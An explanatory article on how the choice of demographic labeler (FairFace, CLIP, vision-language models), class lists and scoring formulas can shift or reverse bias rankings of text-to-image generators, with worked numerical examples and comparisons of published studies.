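# How the choice of attribute classifier affects bias rankings of image generators

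## How image generators are ranked by bias

A text-to-image generator, such as Stable Diffusion, DALL-E, Midjourney or FLUX, turns a written description, called a prompt, into a picture. A prompt such as "a photo of a nurse" doesn't specify gender, race or age, so the generator's training images largely determine these traits in the picture. The results are often lopsided. For *EquiSteer* (2026), Gaintseva, Achara and colleagues generated 1,000 photos of a CEO and 1,000 of a nurse with Stable Diffusion 1.5. About 3% of the CEOs were shown as women, and 0.7% of the nurses as men.

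Researchers use counts like these to rank generators from least to most biased. Bias usually means distance from equal shares, such as half men and half women, or a fifth of the pictures for each of five races. This target is a convention that suits occupation prompts but fits badly when a prompt's wording implies a particular group, as Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026) concede in *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation*.

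A second model, the labeler, normally assigns each picture a gender, a race or an age group for the count. Any ranking therefore depends on the labeler as well as on the generators. In *Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?*, Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2025) found no earlier study that had comprehensively compared labelers with human judgment.

### From prompt to ranking

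Lyu and colleagues' study is an unusually careful example of the procedure. They used 100 neutral prompts, which name no demographic attribute: 40 professions, 30 personality traits, and ten each of activities, objects and places. All followed the form "a photo of one real person who is a lawyer", where "one real" was meant to discourage crowds and stick figures. Three generators, Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), Stable Diffusion 3 Medium and Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0, each produced 20 images per prompt, for 6,000 in all. The repetition matters because a generator starts from fresh random noise each time, so a single picture of a lawyer is almost no evidence of what share of the generator's lawyers are women.

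The next step is to discard unusable images, which made up 12.48% of the total on average. These showed several people, nobody, or someone from behind, so they had no correct label and any label would be noise. Other studies automate this step. *BAFIS* (Klassert, Ulges and Fu, 2026) compared five generators on 21,140 images and used a face detector to remove images without a visible face. *BiasIG* (2026) repeats the question when its labeler returns "unknown" and discards the image after repeated failures. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (Gupta and Brown, 2026) ran the face-analysis package DeepFace with its face check switched off, so it returned a label whether or not it had found a face. The paper reports detected faces in all 8,100 of its images, but that figure is hard to interpret with the check off.

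Each remaining image gets a label, a formula turns the share of images with each label into a score, and the generators are ranked by that score. Lyu and colleagues labeled images by hand and scored SDXL at 0.752, Stable Diffusion 3 at 0.730 and Dreamlike at 0.631, where higher means more biased. The top two are 0.022 apart, so a small amount of labeling error could swap them.

### Why a model does the labeling, and what it records

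Hand labeling does not scale. Lyu and colleagues used only 100 prompts because of the effort involved. Gaintseva and colleagues used a sample of 600 images because covering their full evaluation would have required about 20,000 annotations from each annotator. Meanwhile, *Exploring Bias in over 100 Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) reports about 56,240 text-to-image models on the Hugging Face hub, a public repository. *HoloFair* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes human judgment as subjective and expensive.

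The labelers come from three families:

- Face-attribute classifiers such as FairFace are networks that learned gender, race and age from labeled photographs of faces.
- CLIP, a model that places images and texts in one numerical space, labels a picture by whichever description lies closest to it ("a photo of a male", "a photo of a female").
- Vision-language models (VLMs) take the picture together with a question and answer in words.

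*On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models* (Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung, 2023) describes an assumption behind all these rankings. The true share of, say, women among a generator's pictures is unknown, so a classifier is used to estimate it, and the usual practice is to treat that estimate as the truth. The paper calls the classifier "indispensable" for automated measurement, but shows that a classifier with about 97% accuracy still estimated the true share with a relative error of 4.98%.

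A generated person has no identity, so a "true" label can only record the attribute people perceive in the picture. Gaintseva and colleagues' two annotators gave nearly identical answers for gender, but they disagreed on about one picture in five when assigning race from five classes.

The categories are also coarse. Gender is binary in all these rankings; Lyu and colleagues acknowledge a broader spectrum but note that the detectors they tested support only two values. Klassert and colleagues use four race classes, Onoda and colleagues use five, Gupta and Brown use six, and FairFace's own scheme has seven. Gupta and Brown treat Middle Eastern appearance as its own class. *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* (2025) merges it with White and Latino. Onoda and colleagues drop FairFace's Middle Eastern probability and rescale the rest over their five classes.

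### Three scores

Let D be the number of classes and p the share of images in a class. The **parity gap** is the average distance of the shares from equality:

parity gap = Σ |p − 1/D| / D

A higher score means a more biased generator. With two classes, the score reduces to the distance between either class's share and one half. Klassert and colleagues use the same idea and call it mean absolute deviation.

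The **Fairness Score** turns the scale around, so that 1 means equal shares and higher means less biased:

Fairness Score = 1 − Σ |p − 1/D| / (2(1 − 1/D))

The divisor is the largest value the sum can take, which occurs when every picture falls into one class. In that case, the generator scores 0.

The **model bias score** works prompt by prompt. With m male and f female images for a prompt,

model bias score = the average over prompts of |m − f| / (m + f)

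It runs from 0 to 1, and higher means more biased. Here is an invented generator with four prompts and 20 usable images for each:

| Prompt | Men | Women | Parity gap | \|m − f\| / (m + f) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| engineer | 18 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| pilot | 16 | 4 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| teacher | 8 | 12 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| nurse | 2 | 18 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Average of the four prompts | | | 0.30 | 0.60 |
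| All 80 images together | 44 | 36 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The generator's model bias score is 0.60. Its parity gap is 0.05 when all images are pooled and 0.30 when averaged over prompts. Its Fairness Score, which Onoda and colleagues compute on the pooled images, is 1 − 0.10 = 0.90.

For two classes, the three formulas contain the same information. The model bias score is exactly twice the prompt-averaged parity gap, and the Fairness Score is one minus twice the pooled gap. With more classes, the parity gap is harder to interpret because its maximum falls from 0.50 for two classes to 0.44 for three and 0.32 for five. Gaintseva and colleagues report gaps of 0.381 for gender and 0.172 for race on SDXL. The gender gap is more than twice the race gap, but as percentages of their maximums, the two are 76% and 54%.

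Merging classes also changes the scores. If a generator's pictures are 60% White and 10% each Black, Asian, Indian and Latino, its Fairness Score is 0.50. Merging Latino into White lowers the score to 0.40, even though the pictures are the same.

### Pooling against averaging

The values 0.05 and 0.30 in the table differ because the averaging happens at different stages. Pooling combines all images before computing the score, so a surplus of men among the engineers cancels a surplus of women among the nurses. A generator that draws only male engineers and only female nurses, in equal numbers, gets a pooled Fairness Score of 1, which is perfect, and a model bias score of 1, which is the worst possible.

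The choice between pooling images across prompts and scoring each prompt separately can change how generators rank, even with the same labeler. For example, a second invented generator might draw 14 men and 6 women for every prompt. It looks more biased than the generator in the table when images are pooled (a parity gap of 0.20 against 0.05), but less biased when each prompt is scored separately (a model bias score of 0.40 against 0.60).

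Tests of real generators show that pooling images across occupations can hide imbalances within them. Gupta and Brown tested four generations of Stable Diffusion on 20 occupations. When all images are pooled, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium is clearly more balanced than version 1.5, with 70.1% men against 77.0%. But when the distance from an even split is averaged over occupations, the two are almost the same, at 29.1 points for the newer model and 28.9 for the older. Gaintseva and colleagues scored SDXL with a bias-reduction method called FairImagen at 0.105 pooled and 0.382 averaged over professions. In Onoda and colleagues' tests, FLUX.1-dev drew 65% men overall, but only 52% of the occupation prompts produced both genders in 16 images.

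Averaging per prompt is the better default for choosing a generator, because someone who types one prompt at a time sees the skew for that prompt. However, small samples are rarely split evenly, and taking absolute values makes these chance imbalances look like bias. A generator that picked men and women by coin toss would have an expected model bias score of about 0.18 with 20 images per prompt, and 0.375 with four. Scores from studies with different numbers of images per prompt are therefore not comparable without adjustment.

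### Comparing labelers, comparing rankings

To see how a labeler errs, researchers set its output against human labels in a **confusion matrix**, a table of how often each true class receives each label. An invented example with 100 pictures:

| | Labeled male | Labeled female |
|---|---|---|
| 60 men | 57 | 3 |
| 40 women | 10 | 30 |

**Recall** is the share of a class that the labeler labels correctly. It is 95% for men (57 of 60) and 75% for women (30 of 40). The labeler is correct on 87 of the 100 pictures, but it mislabels 10 women as men and only 3 men as women, so it labels 67% of the pictures as men when the true share is 60%.

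Raw agreement overstates a labeler's skill when one class dominates, because guessing the common class is often right. **Cohen's kappa** corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance, then dividing by the largest value that difference could take. In the example, chance agreement is 0.60 × 0.67 + 0.40 × 0.33 = 0.534, so kappa is (0.87 − 0.534) / (1 − 0.534), or 0.72. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement at chance level. Lyu and colleagues' annotators reached 0.86 on gender. Kappa can also compare two automatic labelers without treating either as correct.

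**Kendall's tau** measures how closely two rankings agree. It is the number of pairs of generators that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. Four generators make six pairs, so if two adjacent generators trade places, tau is (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67. With three generators, the same swap gives 0.33, so tau is a coarse measure for short lists.

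Chen and colleagues rank eight generators by bias, first on neutral prompts and then with a combined score that also counts each generator's near-worst results on loaded prompts such as "a photo of a professional person". SDXL comes first on neutral prompts and seventh on the combined score. The two rankings agree on the order of 15 of the 28 pairs of generators and disagree on 13, which gives a Kendall's tau of 0.07, close to the 0 expected from random orderings. Both rankings use the same labeler, so these differences come from the prompts and the score, and a fair test of labelers has to hold both fixed.

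With those fixed, a change of labeler can do two quite different things. A **level shift** moves the scores and leaves the order intact. Onoda and colleagues measured the race balance of two generators with three labelers (Fairness Score, higher is less biased):

| Labeler | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | FLUX.1-dev |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.423 | 0.331 |
| VLM (Qwen2.5-VL) | 0.286 | 0.117 |
| FairFace | 0.494 | 0.387 |

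The bias scores vary a great deal between classifiers, but FLUX.1-dev comes out more biased than Stable Diffusion with each one. The variation is therefore harmless within one study, but it can mislead readers who compare scores across studies. A reader who compared one paper's FairFace score for FLUX.1-dev (0.387) with another paper's VLM score for Stable Diffusion (0.286) would rank the two generators in the wrong order.

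A **rank reversal** swaps the order of the generators, as happened with two of the seven detectors that Lyu and colleagues tested. This is damaging for someone choosing a generator because it leads them to the more biased product, whereas a score that is too high for every candidate does not affect the choice. A study with a single labeler cannot detect a reversal. Klassert and colleagues ranked their generators with FairFace alone, Gupta and Brown with DeepFace alone, and Chen and colleagues with a classifier of their own, so a buyer cannot tell from any of those three rankings whether another labeler would have put the generators in a different order.

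## Choosing the labelers: FairFace, CLIP and vision-language models

Labelers can disagree about a picture even when none of them has made a mistake. One classifies a cropped face, while another classifies the whole scene. The number of race classes also differs, with seven in one labeler and four in another. Some return no label when they find no face, but others always return one. An invented picture from the prompt "a photo of a nurse" illustrates where these differences enter. It shows a person in blue scrubs in a hospital corridor, with a colleague out of focus in the background.

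### FairFace: find a face, then classify it

FairFace is both a dataset and the classifier trained on it. Kärkkäinen and Joo (2019) built the dataset from 108,501 photographs of faces, mostly from Flickr, because existing face datasets consisted largely of White people. To label the nurse picture, a face detector first draws a box around each face, and software crops the picture to each box, often with a margin. The crop removes most of the scrubs and the corridor, and the classifier labels the colleague only if the user chose to keep more than one face. Each crop then goes to a ResNet-34, an image-recognition network with 34 layers, which outputs probabilities for two genders, several age groups and seven race classes: White, Black, Indian, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Middle Eastern and Latino. The class with the highest probability becomes the label.

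If the detector finds no face, the picture gets no label. How often that happens depends on the detector and the pictures. Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026), in *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, ran the detector that comes with FairFace on portraits from eight generators. It found no face in at most 1.8% of any generator's neutral portraits, but in 29.1% of the "fearful" portraits from Wan2.1. Several generators tended to draw frightened people with both hands over their faces. Onoda and colleagues switched detectors because two others missed many faces in Stable Diffusion 3.5 portraits, and the replacement still found no face in 4.4% of that generator's pictures. Two studies that both report "FairFace" labels may therefore have labeled different subsets of comparable pictures, which can itself affect a ranking.

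Kärkkäinen and Joo based FairFace's seven race classes on the US Census Bureau's list, but they treated Latino as a race that people can judge from a face and split off groups that looked distinct to them. They dropped Native Americans and Pacific Islanders because they found very few pictures of either group. Three crowd workers labeled each photograph, and the researchers kept a label if at least two workers chose it. If all three chose different labels, three more workers labeled the photograph, and the researchers discarded it if those three also disagreed.

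A FairFace label is thus a prediction of how crowd workers would label a face, which is close to what a study of perceived attributes needs. However, the network was not trained on the photographs that the workers disagreed about most, and workers could easily disagree as much about a generated face.

The training photographs also influence which way a classifier errs. Kärkkäinen and Joo trained the same network on FairFace and other face datasets, then tested all the versions on new photographs from Twitter, news outlets and protests. The version trained on LFWA+ leaned heavily toward "male" and was 32 percentage points more accurate on men than on women. The version trained on CelebA, a celebrity dataset with more women than men, tended toward "female". For the version trained on FairFace, the gap in accuracy between men and women was under one point.

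### CLIP: pick the closest description

CLIP needs neither a detected face nor any demographic training labels. It learned from pictures and their captions, and it can sort pictures into classes it has never had examples of, which is why researchers call this use "zero-shot". CLIP turns the nurse picture and the description of each class into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and measures the similarity s between the picture's embedding and each description's. A formula called the softmax converts the similarities into probabilities:

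probability of class d = exp(γ · s_d) / Σ exp(γ · s_k)

The sum runs over all the classes, and γ is a scale that CLIP learned in training, about 100 in the released models. With a scale this large, a small difference in similarity produces a confident label. If the nurse picture has a similarity of 0.26 to the female description and 0.24 to the male one, the probabilities are 88% and 12%.

The probabilities add up to 1 whatever the picture shows, so the classifier labels even a photograph of an empty corridor as male or female. A user can discard every picture whose best class falls below a threshold, such as 80%. This removes close calls but may well keep the empty corridor, because the softmax only compares the descriptions with one another and does not measure how well either one fits the picture.

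A single description per class is unreliable, so careful users average several. For race, Onoda and colleagues wrote eight descriptions each for White and Black and six each for Asian, Indian and Latino. The White set includes "a photo of a Caucasian person" and "a portrait of a European face". They averaged the embeddings within each set and compared pictures with the average. They chose the wording by testing it on labeled FairFace photographs, so their CLIP labeler is partly tuned to FairFace's class definitions.

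CLIP's developers showed early on that its labels can depend heavily on the list of descriptions it chooses from. On FairFace photographs, its gender accuracy exceeded 95% for every race group. They then had it choose among 14 combinations of race and gender and seven degrading classes, three related to crime and four non-human. CLIP put 35.0% of the children aged three to nine into one of the degrading classes. When "child" was added to the list, that share fell to 4.3% with the same photographs and network.

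CLIP also processes clothing and background, such as scrubs or a corridor, unless the picture is cropped first. On photographs of members of Congress, CLIP's developers found that it attached the labels "executive" and "doctor" to men more often than to women. A labeler with such associations might treat a white coat as weak evidence of a man and so exaggerate the stereotype that a study of occupations is trying to measure. The risk is probably small when the face is clear, since CLIP classified the gender of every member of Congress correctly. *Embedding Arithmetic* (Sambandham and Schön, 2026) avoided most of the problem by cropping each picture to the face before labeling it.

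### Vision-language models: ask a question

One of two common ways to question a VLM about the nurse picture is to ask a single question for each attribute, as *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models* (2026) did. For gender, the model had to answer with one word, "male" or "female". For race, it had to give a letter from A to G, each standing for one of FairFace's seven classes. The study counted any other answer as wrong, which is sensible in an accuracy test. That rule doesn't work for a bias count, where the right answer is unknown and researchers have to either repeat the question or drop the invalid reply.

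Onoda and colleagues instead asked a small version of Qwen2.5-VL a separate yes-or-no question for each class, such as "Does the person in this image appear Latino?" For each question, they compared the probabilities that the model assigned to "Yes" and "No" as its next word, then labeled the image with the class that had the strongest "Yes". These scores need not add up to 1, so the nurse might get 0.71 for Latino and 0.66 for White, and be labeled Latino. A model that had to choose one letter from a list might well output White.

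A VLM can also answer "uncertain" if the question allows it. Dropping those pictures changes the measured gender shares unless they are a random sample of the output. Suppose a generator draws 50 clear men, 30 clear women and 20 people who could be either. If a forced choice labels 18 of the 20 as women and 2 as men, the men's share is 52%. If the VLM labels all 20 "uncertain" and the study drops them, the men's share is 50 out of 80, or 62.5%.

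The effect of wording is easier to show for text than for pictures. *Who Gets Counted?* (2026) had language models guess race and gender from people's names. One version of its race instruction asked for "ethnic or cultural background", used different class names and offered "Uncertain" as an answer. One version of the gender instruction asked which gender a romanized Chinese name is more commonly associated with. The results for the same 200 Chinese names differed greatly between the four gender wordings. Romanized Chinese names contain little information about gender, so labels for clear portraits probably depend much less on wording. For ambiguous faces, however, the wording can determine whether a picture is assigned to a class or left out of the count.

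The model's version matters too. *BiasIG* tested two versions of a VLM called MiniCPM-V on the same 1,000 generated images. From version 2 to version 2.5, accuracy on age rose from 32.4% to 61.5%, but accuracy on race fell from 88.5% to 78.9%. If a study updated the labeler after labeling half the generators, part of the measured difference between the two halves would come from the update.

### The same labels, a different list of classes

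Published scores often use fewer than FairFace's seven classes. Onoda and colleagues reduce them to five by dropping the Middle Eastern probability, rescaling the rest, and merging East Asian and Southeast Asian into one class.

Suppose FairFace gives the nurse a probability of 0.45 for Middle Eastern, 0.30 for White, 0.15 for Latino and 0.10 for the other four classes together. With seven classes, the label is Middle Eastern. The translation to five classes drops Middle Eastern, which leaves White with 0.30 of the remaining 0.55, or 55%, so the picture is counted as White. Merging classes can also change a label. A face with 0.35 for Latino, 0.30 for East Asian and 0.25 for Southeast Asian is Latino under seven classes but Asian under five, because the two Asian probabilities are added together.

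Over many pictures, this can change a ranking. The table shows 100 invented pictures from each of two generators. For generator A, the translation relabels the 14 Middle Eastern pictures as White (9), Latino (3) and Indian (2). For generator B, it relabels one of the two Middle Eastern pictures as White and the other as Latino. For simplicity, merging the two Asian classes changes no other labels in this example.

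| | A, seven classes | A, five classes | B, seven classes | B, five classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 40 | 49 | 42 | 43 |
| Black | 8 | 8 | 12 | 12 |
| Indian | 8 | 10 | 12 | 12 |
| Latino | 10 | 13 | 14 | 15 |
| East Asian | 12 | – | 9 | – |
| Southeast Asian | 8 | – | 9 | – |
| Asian (merged) | – | 20 | – | 18 |
| Middle Eastern | 14 | – | 2 | – |
| Fairness Score (higher is less biased) | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.71 |

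Generator A is slightly less biased than B with seven classes but clearly more biased with five, even though the pictures and the network's output probabilities are the same. The ranking reverses because the five-class list omits a group that A generated, and most of those pictures now add to A's White surplus.

A study could also discard the Middle Eastern pictures instead of relabeling them, which would leave A with a White share of 47%, or count them all as White, which would give a share of 54%. Two studies that both labeled race with FairFace may therefore have used different procedures, and a reader needs to know which one each used to compare them.

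### Head-to-head tests of accuracy

Three studies from 2026 tested labelers on generated pictures before relying on one. Two chose FairFace, and the third left it out of its comparison.

*BiasIG* is the one that left it out. Its test set was 1,000 generated images, balanced across sex, race and age, and ten trained annotators of varied backgrounds cross-checked the labels. CLIP was right on 87.2% of the images for sex, 71.4% for race and 37.9% for age. InternVL, a VLM, scored 100%, 74.3% and 82.1%. The study used three age groups, so CLIP did little better on age than random guessing, which would get about a third right. On race, InternVL led CLIP by only about three points, and both were wrong on more than a quarter of the images.

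*BiasIG* solved this by training InternVL further on FairFace's photographs, which raised its scores to 98.6% on race and 95.2% on age. (The paper reports 195,028 training images, but the original dataset has 108,501, so some photographs presumably appear more than once.) Much of the gain may come from learning where FairFace draws the boundaries between classes rather than from seeing faces more accurately, though knowing those boundaries would still be useful for a labeler.

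*BiasIG* leaves out the FairFace classifier itself on the grounds that such networks cannot tell which person in a picture is the subject and confuse that person with the crowd behind. This is a reasonable worry for the nurse and the blurred colleague, but it matters little for a portrait of one person. A simple rule such as "keep the largest face", which Onoda and colleagues used, handles many of the cases in between. *BiasIG* does not measure how often the problem occurs.

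Wei and colleagues ran a far larger test and made a different choice. They prompted eight generators for every combination of two genders, five races and five age groups, such as "a photorealistic portrait of a young Asian female", and collected 40,000 images. They then compared FairFace with DeepFace and a similar package, InsightFace. FairFace was the most accurate on every attribute. Its accuracy on gender was 99.2%, against 81.3% for DeepFace and 77.5% for InsightFace. Its accuracy on age was 70.7%, while the other two were below 40%.

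Sambandham and Schön compared CLIP with FairFace and DeepFace. They prompted a single generator, FLUX.1-dev, for portraits in 12 groups (two genders and six races). FairFace and CLIP both identified gender without error. On race, FairFace scored 92.8%, DeepFace 88.4% and CLIP 84.8%.

| | *BiasIG* | Wei and colleagues | Sambandham and Schön |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference label | Ten annotators | The prompt | The prompt |
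| Race classes | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| FairFace: gender / race / age | not tested | 99.2 / 78.9 / 70.7 | 100 / 92.8 / not tested |
| DeepFace: gender / race / age | not tested | 81.3 / 75.8 / 37.3 | 95.7 / 88.4 / not tested |
| CLIP: gender / race / age | 87.2 / 71.4 / 37.9 | not tested | 100 / 84.8 / not tested |
| InternVL, before extra training: gender / race / age | 100 / 74.3 / 82.1 | not tested | not tested |

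None of the three tests compares FairFace with a VLM directly. On race, *BiasIG*'s specially trained model scored 98.6% and FairFace scored 92.8%, but these scores don't show which is better because the images, classes and reference labels all differ.

### Why the tests disagree

A labeler's measured accuracy also depends on the pictures and how the labels are scored. CLIP labels gender perfectly in one column of the table but gets one picture in eight wrong in another. DeepFace's gender accuracy differs by 14 percentage points between two studies. FairFace does better with six race classes than with five, although more classes should make the task harder.

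When labels are scored against the prompt, the generator's errors are counted as the labeler's. If a generator is asked for a middle-aged person and draws a 30-year-old, a labeler that answers "20–39" is correct but is marked wrong. This is likely to be common for age. *BiasIG* found that generators follow instructions about age less well than instructions about sex, which they follow well, and Wei and colleagues found that the teenagers and young adults in their images were often impossible to tell apart. FairFace's score of 70.7% on age therefore probably understates its accuracy.

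For gender, the bias probably runs the other way. A prompt that says "female" tends to produce someone unmistakably female, but bias studies have to label images from neutral prompts, which sometimes produce ambiguous faces. The scores of 99% and 100% on prompted portraits are therefore best read as an upper limit.

The class list matters just as much. When Wei and colleagues merged Indian and Latino, FairFace's accuracy on race rose from 78.9% to 87.9%, while DeepFace's rose only from 75.8% to 80.2%. FairFace gained more because many of its errors came from confusing those two classes. *BiasIG* has no Latino class, on the grounds that Latinos are an ethnicity whose members vary widely in appearance. Sambandham and Schön saw FairFace often label Hispanic and Middle Eastern faces as Indian, and dropped both groups from their main study.

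People also have trouble labeling Middle Eastern and Latino faces. Wei and colleagues showed 300 generated portraits to 19 raters, whose labels matched the prompt for 97% of the Black faces, 96% of the Asian faces and 89% of the White faces. The raters called the Middle Eastern faces "Indian" more often than "Middle Eastern", and split the Latino faces almost evenly between "Latino" and "Middle Eastern". The study is small, and generated Middle Eastern faces are not a representative sample of real ones. Still, if people cannot agree on these labels, a classifier's accuracy on them means little. Dropping the hard classes from the label list raises the reported accuracy, but the generator still produces those faces, and when the prompt is neutral the classifier must assign them to one of the remaining classes.

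Image style is the hardest factor to isolate. Cropped, well-lit portraits from a single generator are easy to classify, which probably helps explain the high scores in Sambandham and Schön's test. Software settings may also explain why their DeepFace result differs from Wei and colleagues'.

An average accuracy score can reveal little about a classifier. Onoda and colleagues compared CLIP and FairFace on real photographs from FairFace's own validation set, with 500 for each of five races. CLIP's balanced accuracy, the average of its recalls for the five races, was 0.767. FairFace scored higher than CLIP (0.805) on the photographs in which it found a face, but lower (0.755) if the others count as errors.

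FairFace and CLIP have similar average accuracy but make very different errors. FairFace recognized 83% of the White faces and CLIP only 52%, because CLIP labeled 212 of the 500 as Latino. A generator that draws mostly White people could therefore look considerably more diverse under CLIP than it is, which matters more for a bias ranking than the difference in average accuracy.

### When errors cancel

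Wei and colleagues argue that labeler error threatens some findings more than others. They compared each generator's neutral portraits with the world population, and labeling errors directly affect that comparison. If FairFace misses some of the White faces, the generator looks closer to the world population than it is. They also compared each generator's portraits before and after adding a word such as "angry" or "disgusted" to the prompt. The same labeler classified both sets, so an error that stays constant has much less influence on the difference.

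The argument holds only if the error stays constant, so Wei and colleagues checked. FairFace's recall for each gender stayed between 0.97 and 1.00 under all six emotions. Its recall for White faces varied more, at 0.70 for happy faces and 0.80 for disgusted ones. They take this as a sign that the classifier does not inflate the White count under negative emotions. That seems backwards, because higher recall means the classifier misses fewer White faces, so the change in recall pushes the count in the same direction as their finding that negative emotions produce more White faces.

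The drift in recall is far too small to explain the result. The reported share of White faces rose from 49.0% under neutral prompts to 81.4% under "disgusted". If the true share had stayed at 65% and recall had risen from 0.70 to 0.80, recognized White faces would have risen only from about 46% of the pictures to 52%.

A ranking of generators falls between these two kinds of comparison. The labeler is the same for every generator, but the pictures come from different sources, so the errors cancel only if the labeler errs in the same way on each generator's style. Wei and colleagues' inspection of their images suggests that this is not safe to assume. Hunyuan and Stable Diffusion 3.5 produced Indian faces that closely resembled Latino ones. Kolors, SANA and FLUX produced middle-aged people who looked older than those from Qwen-Image and Wan2.1. A labeler that handles one of these styles well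 may do badly on another, which would add a different error to each generator's score.

### Matching the labeler to the job

FairFace is a sound default for labeling gender in clear portraits of one person. It came first or tied for first in both of the 2026 tests that included it, its training data is well documented, and its labels don't depend on how a question is worded. However, it can only choose from a fixed list of classes, and it needs a visible face. It is also the natural starting point for race, if the study reports how it translated FairFace's seven race classes and treats the Latino, Indian and Middle Eastern shares with suspicion.

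CLIP can label anything a user can describe, and it still works when a face is too blurred for a face detector. Onoda and colleagues used it to train their generator because face detectors may fail on the quick, rough images produced during training. The evidence on race and age is poor enough that CLIP should not be the only labeler for either.

A VLM is the best choice for busy scenes because the prompt can specify which person to label and allow "unknown" as an answer. InternVL also did far better than CLIP on age. However, a VLM has the most settings that can change the outcome: the model, its version, the wording of the question, the answer options and the rule for handling answers outside those options.

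Even an accurate labeler should not be the only one used to evaluate a generator that it helped to train or steer. The labeler's score can improve because the generator draws a wider range of people, or because it drifts toward pictures that the labeler gets wrong. For example, CLIP labels many White faces as Latino, so a generator trained with CLIP to draw Latino faces could improve its score partly by drawing White faces that CLIP mislabels. Onoda and colleagues guarded against this by also scoring their generator with FairFace and a VLM. As they strengthened one training setting, the CLIP score kept rising after the other two had leveled off.

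The same caution applies to *BiasIG*'s proposal to use its bias scores as feedback to improve generators. A generator tuned on those scores would need a different labeler for its final test, preferably not FairFace. *BiasIG*'s labeler learned to label race and age from FairFace's photographs, so the two probably share some mistakes.

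## How labeling errors reverse a ranking

A labeler that misses some of the women makes every generator look more male than it is. A bias score measures distance from an equal split, and a labeler that errs more on one gender changes which actual mix of men and women looks equal. The ranking can therefore change even though every generator gets the same treatment.

The "true" share in the calculation is the share that human viewers perceive as women. Dong and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements*, recommend a narrow definition of this kind because a labeler can measure perceived gender but cannot predict gender identity. They consider every algorithmic prediction of gender illegitimate because it restricts people's freedom to determine their own gender. They accept, however, that such predictions can validly measure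 discrimination against women.

### The shifted parity point

Let p be the true share of women among a generator's pictures, a the labeler's recall for women and b its recall for men. The labeler's count of women includes the women it recognizes and the men it mistakes for women:

measured share = p·a + (1 − p)(1 − b) = (1 − b) + (a + b − 1)·p

Counting labels like this is called "classify and count". *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (2025) notes that this method gives biased estimates of each group's share when new data differ in certain ways from the classifier's training data.

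The formula is linear in p, with slope a + b − 1. The slope is 0 for a labeler that ignores the picture and guesses. It is positive for any labeler that does better, so the generator with more women always gets the higher measured share.

The order of the bias scores may not. The measured share equals 50% when

p = (b − 0.5) / (a + b − 1)

Take a labeler with a recall of 0.80 for women and 0.98 for men. Its parity point is 0.48 / 0.78 = 0.615, so a generator has to draw 61.5% women to look balanced. Here is what that does to two invented generators:

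| | Generator A | Generator B |
|---|---|---|
| True share of women | 45% | 58% |
| True parity gap | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Measured share of women | 37.1% | 47.2% |
| Measured parity gap | 0.129 | 0.028 |

Generator A is the less biased of the two, but its measured gap is more than four times as large as B's.

B draws more women than A. If the average of their true shares is above 50%, B is further from parity than A, so A is less biased; if the average is below 50%, B is less biased. The labeler's scores follow the same rule, with the shifted parity point of 61.5% in place of 50%. **Two generators therefore swap when the average of their true shares lies between 50% and the shifted parity point.** Here the average is 51.5%, so they swap. Generators with 20% and 30% women average 25%, so they keep their order.

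The distance from 0.5 to the shifted point is (b − a) / (2(a + b − 1)), which is zero whenever the two recalls are equal. A labeler with a recall of 0.80 for both women and men is worse than the one in the example, but it would rank A and B correctly, with gaps of 0.030 and 0.048, because its errors shrink both gaps by the same factor. The difference between the recalls therefore matters more for a ranking than the average accuracy does. The errors still make each bias look smaller than it is. *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (2024) likewise found that ignoring errors in inferred demographics can understate the skew in who sees an advertisement.

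The recalls that Teo and colleagues published for their classifiers show how far the point moves in practice. The last column is the share of generator pairs that would swap if true shares were spread evenly between 0% and 100%:

| Labeler | Recall for each class | Looks balanced at | Pairs that swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, gender | 0.998 / 0.975 | 48.8% | 2% |
| ResNet-18, gender | 0.947 / 0.983 | 51.9% | 4% |
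| VGG-16, gender | 0.801 / 0.919 | 58.2% | 15% |
| ResNet-18, "young" | 0.749 / 0.852 | 58.6% | 16% |
| The invented labeler | 0.80 / 0.98 | 61.5% | 20% |

The "young" classifier reversed a ranking when Teo and colleagues tested it on celebrity photographs, mixed in known proportions to stand in for a generator's output. The measured share of one class was 45.0% when its true share was 50%, and 51.0% when its true share was 60%. The balanced set therefore had a measured gap of 0.050, while the unbalanced set had a gap of only 0.010 and ranked as less biased. At a true share of 70%, the measured share was 57.0%, a gap of 0.070, so that set correctly ranked as more biased than the balanced one. This agrees with the condition, since the average of 50% and 70% is 60%, just past the shifted point of 58.6%.

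The same study also tested two actual generators, StyleGAN2 and StyleSwin, which produce faces without a text prompt. By hand count, 64.2% of StyleGAN2's faces and 65.6% of StyleSwin's were women. All five gender classifiers correctly ranked StyleSwin further from parity, because both generators lie beyond all the shifted points. The scores still varied widely between classifiers. For example, StyleGAN2's gap was 0.032 with VGG-16 and 0.153 with CLIP.

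### Large skews can swap too

A ranking can reverse even when neither generator is nearly balanced, because the condition concerns the average of their two shares. For example, a generator with 15% women and another with 90% average 52.5%. Their true gaps are 0.35 and 0.40, but the invented labeler measures them as 0.363 and 0.222. It mislabels a fifth of the women, who make up most of the second generator's images, and hardly any of the men, who make up most of the first's.

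Opposite skews like these are common when a study scores each prompt separately. Suppose generator C draws women in 15% of its images for every prompt, while generator D draws them in 10% for half the prompts, such as engineers, and 90% for the other half, such as nurses. The true model bias scores are 0.70 for C and 0.80 for D, but the labeler's errors change them to 0.73 and 0.62. The ranking reverses even though neither generator is close to balanced on any prompt.

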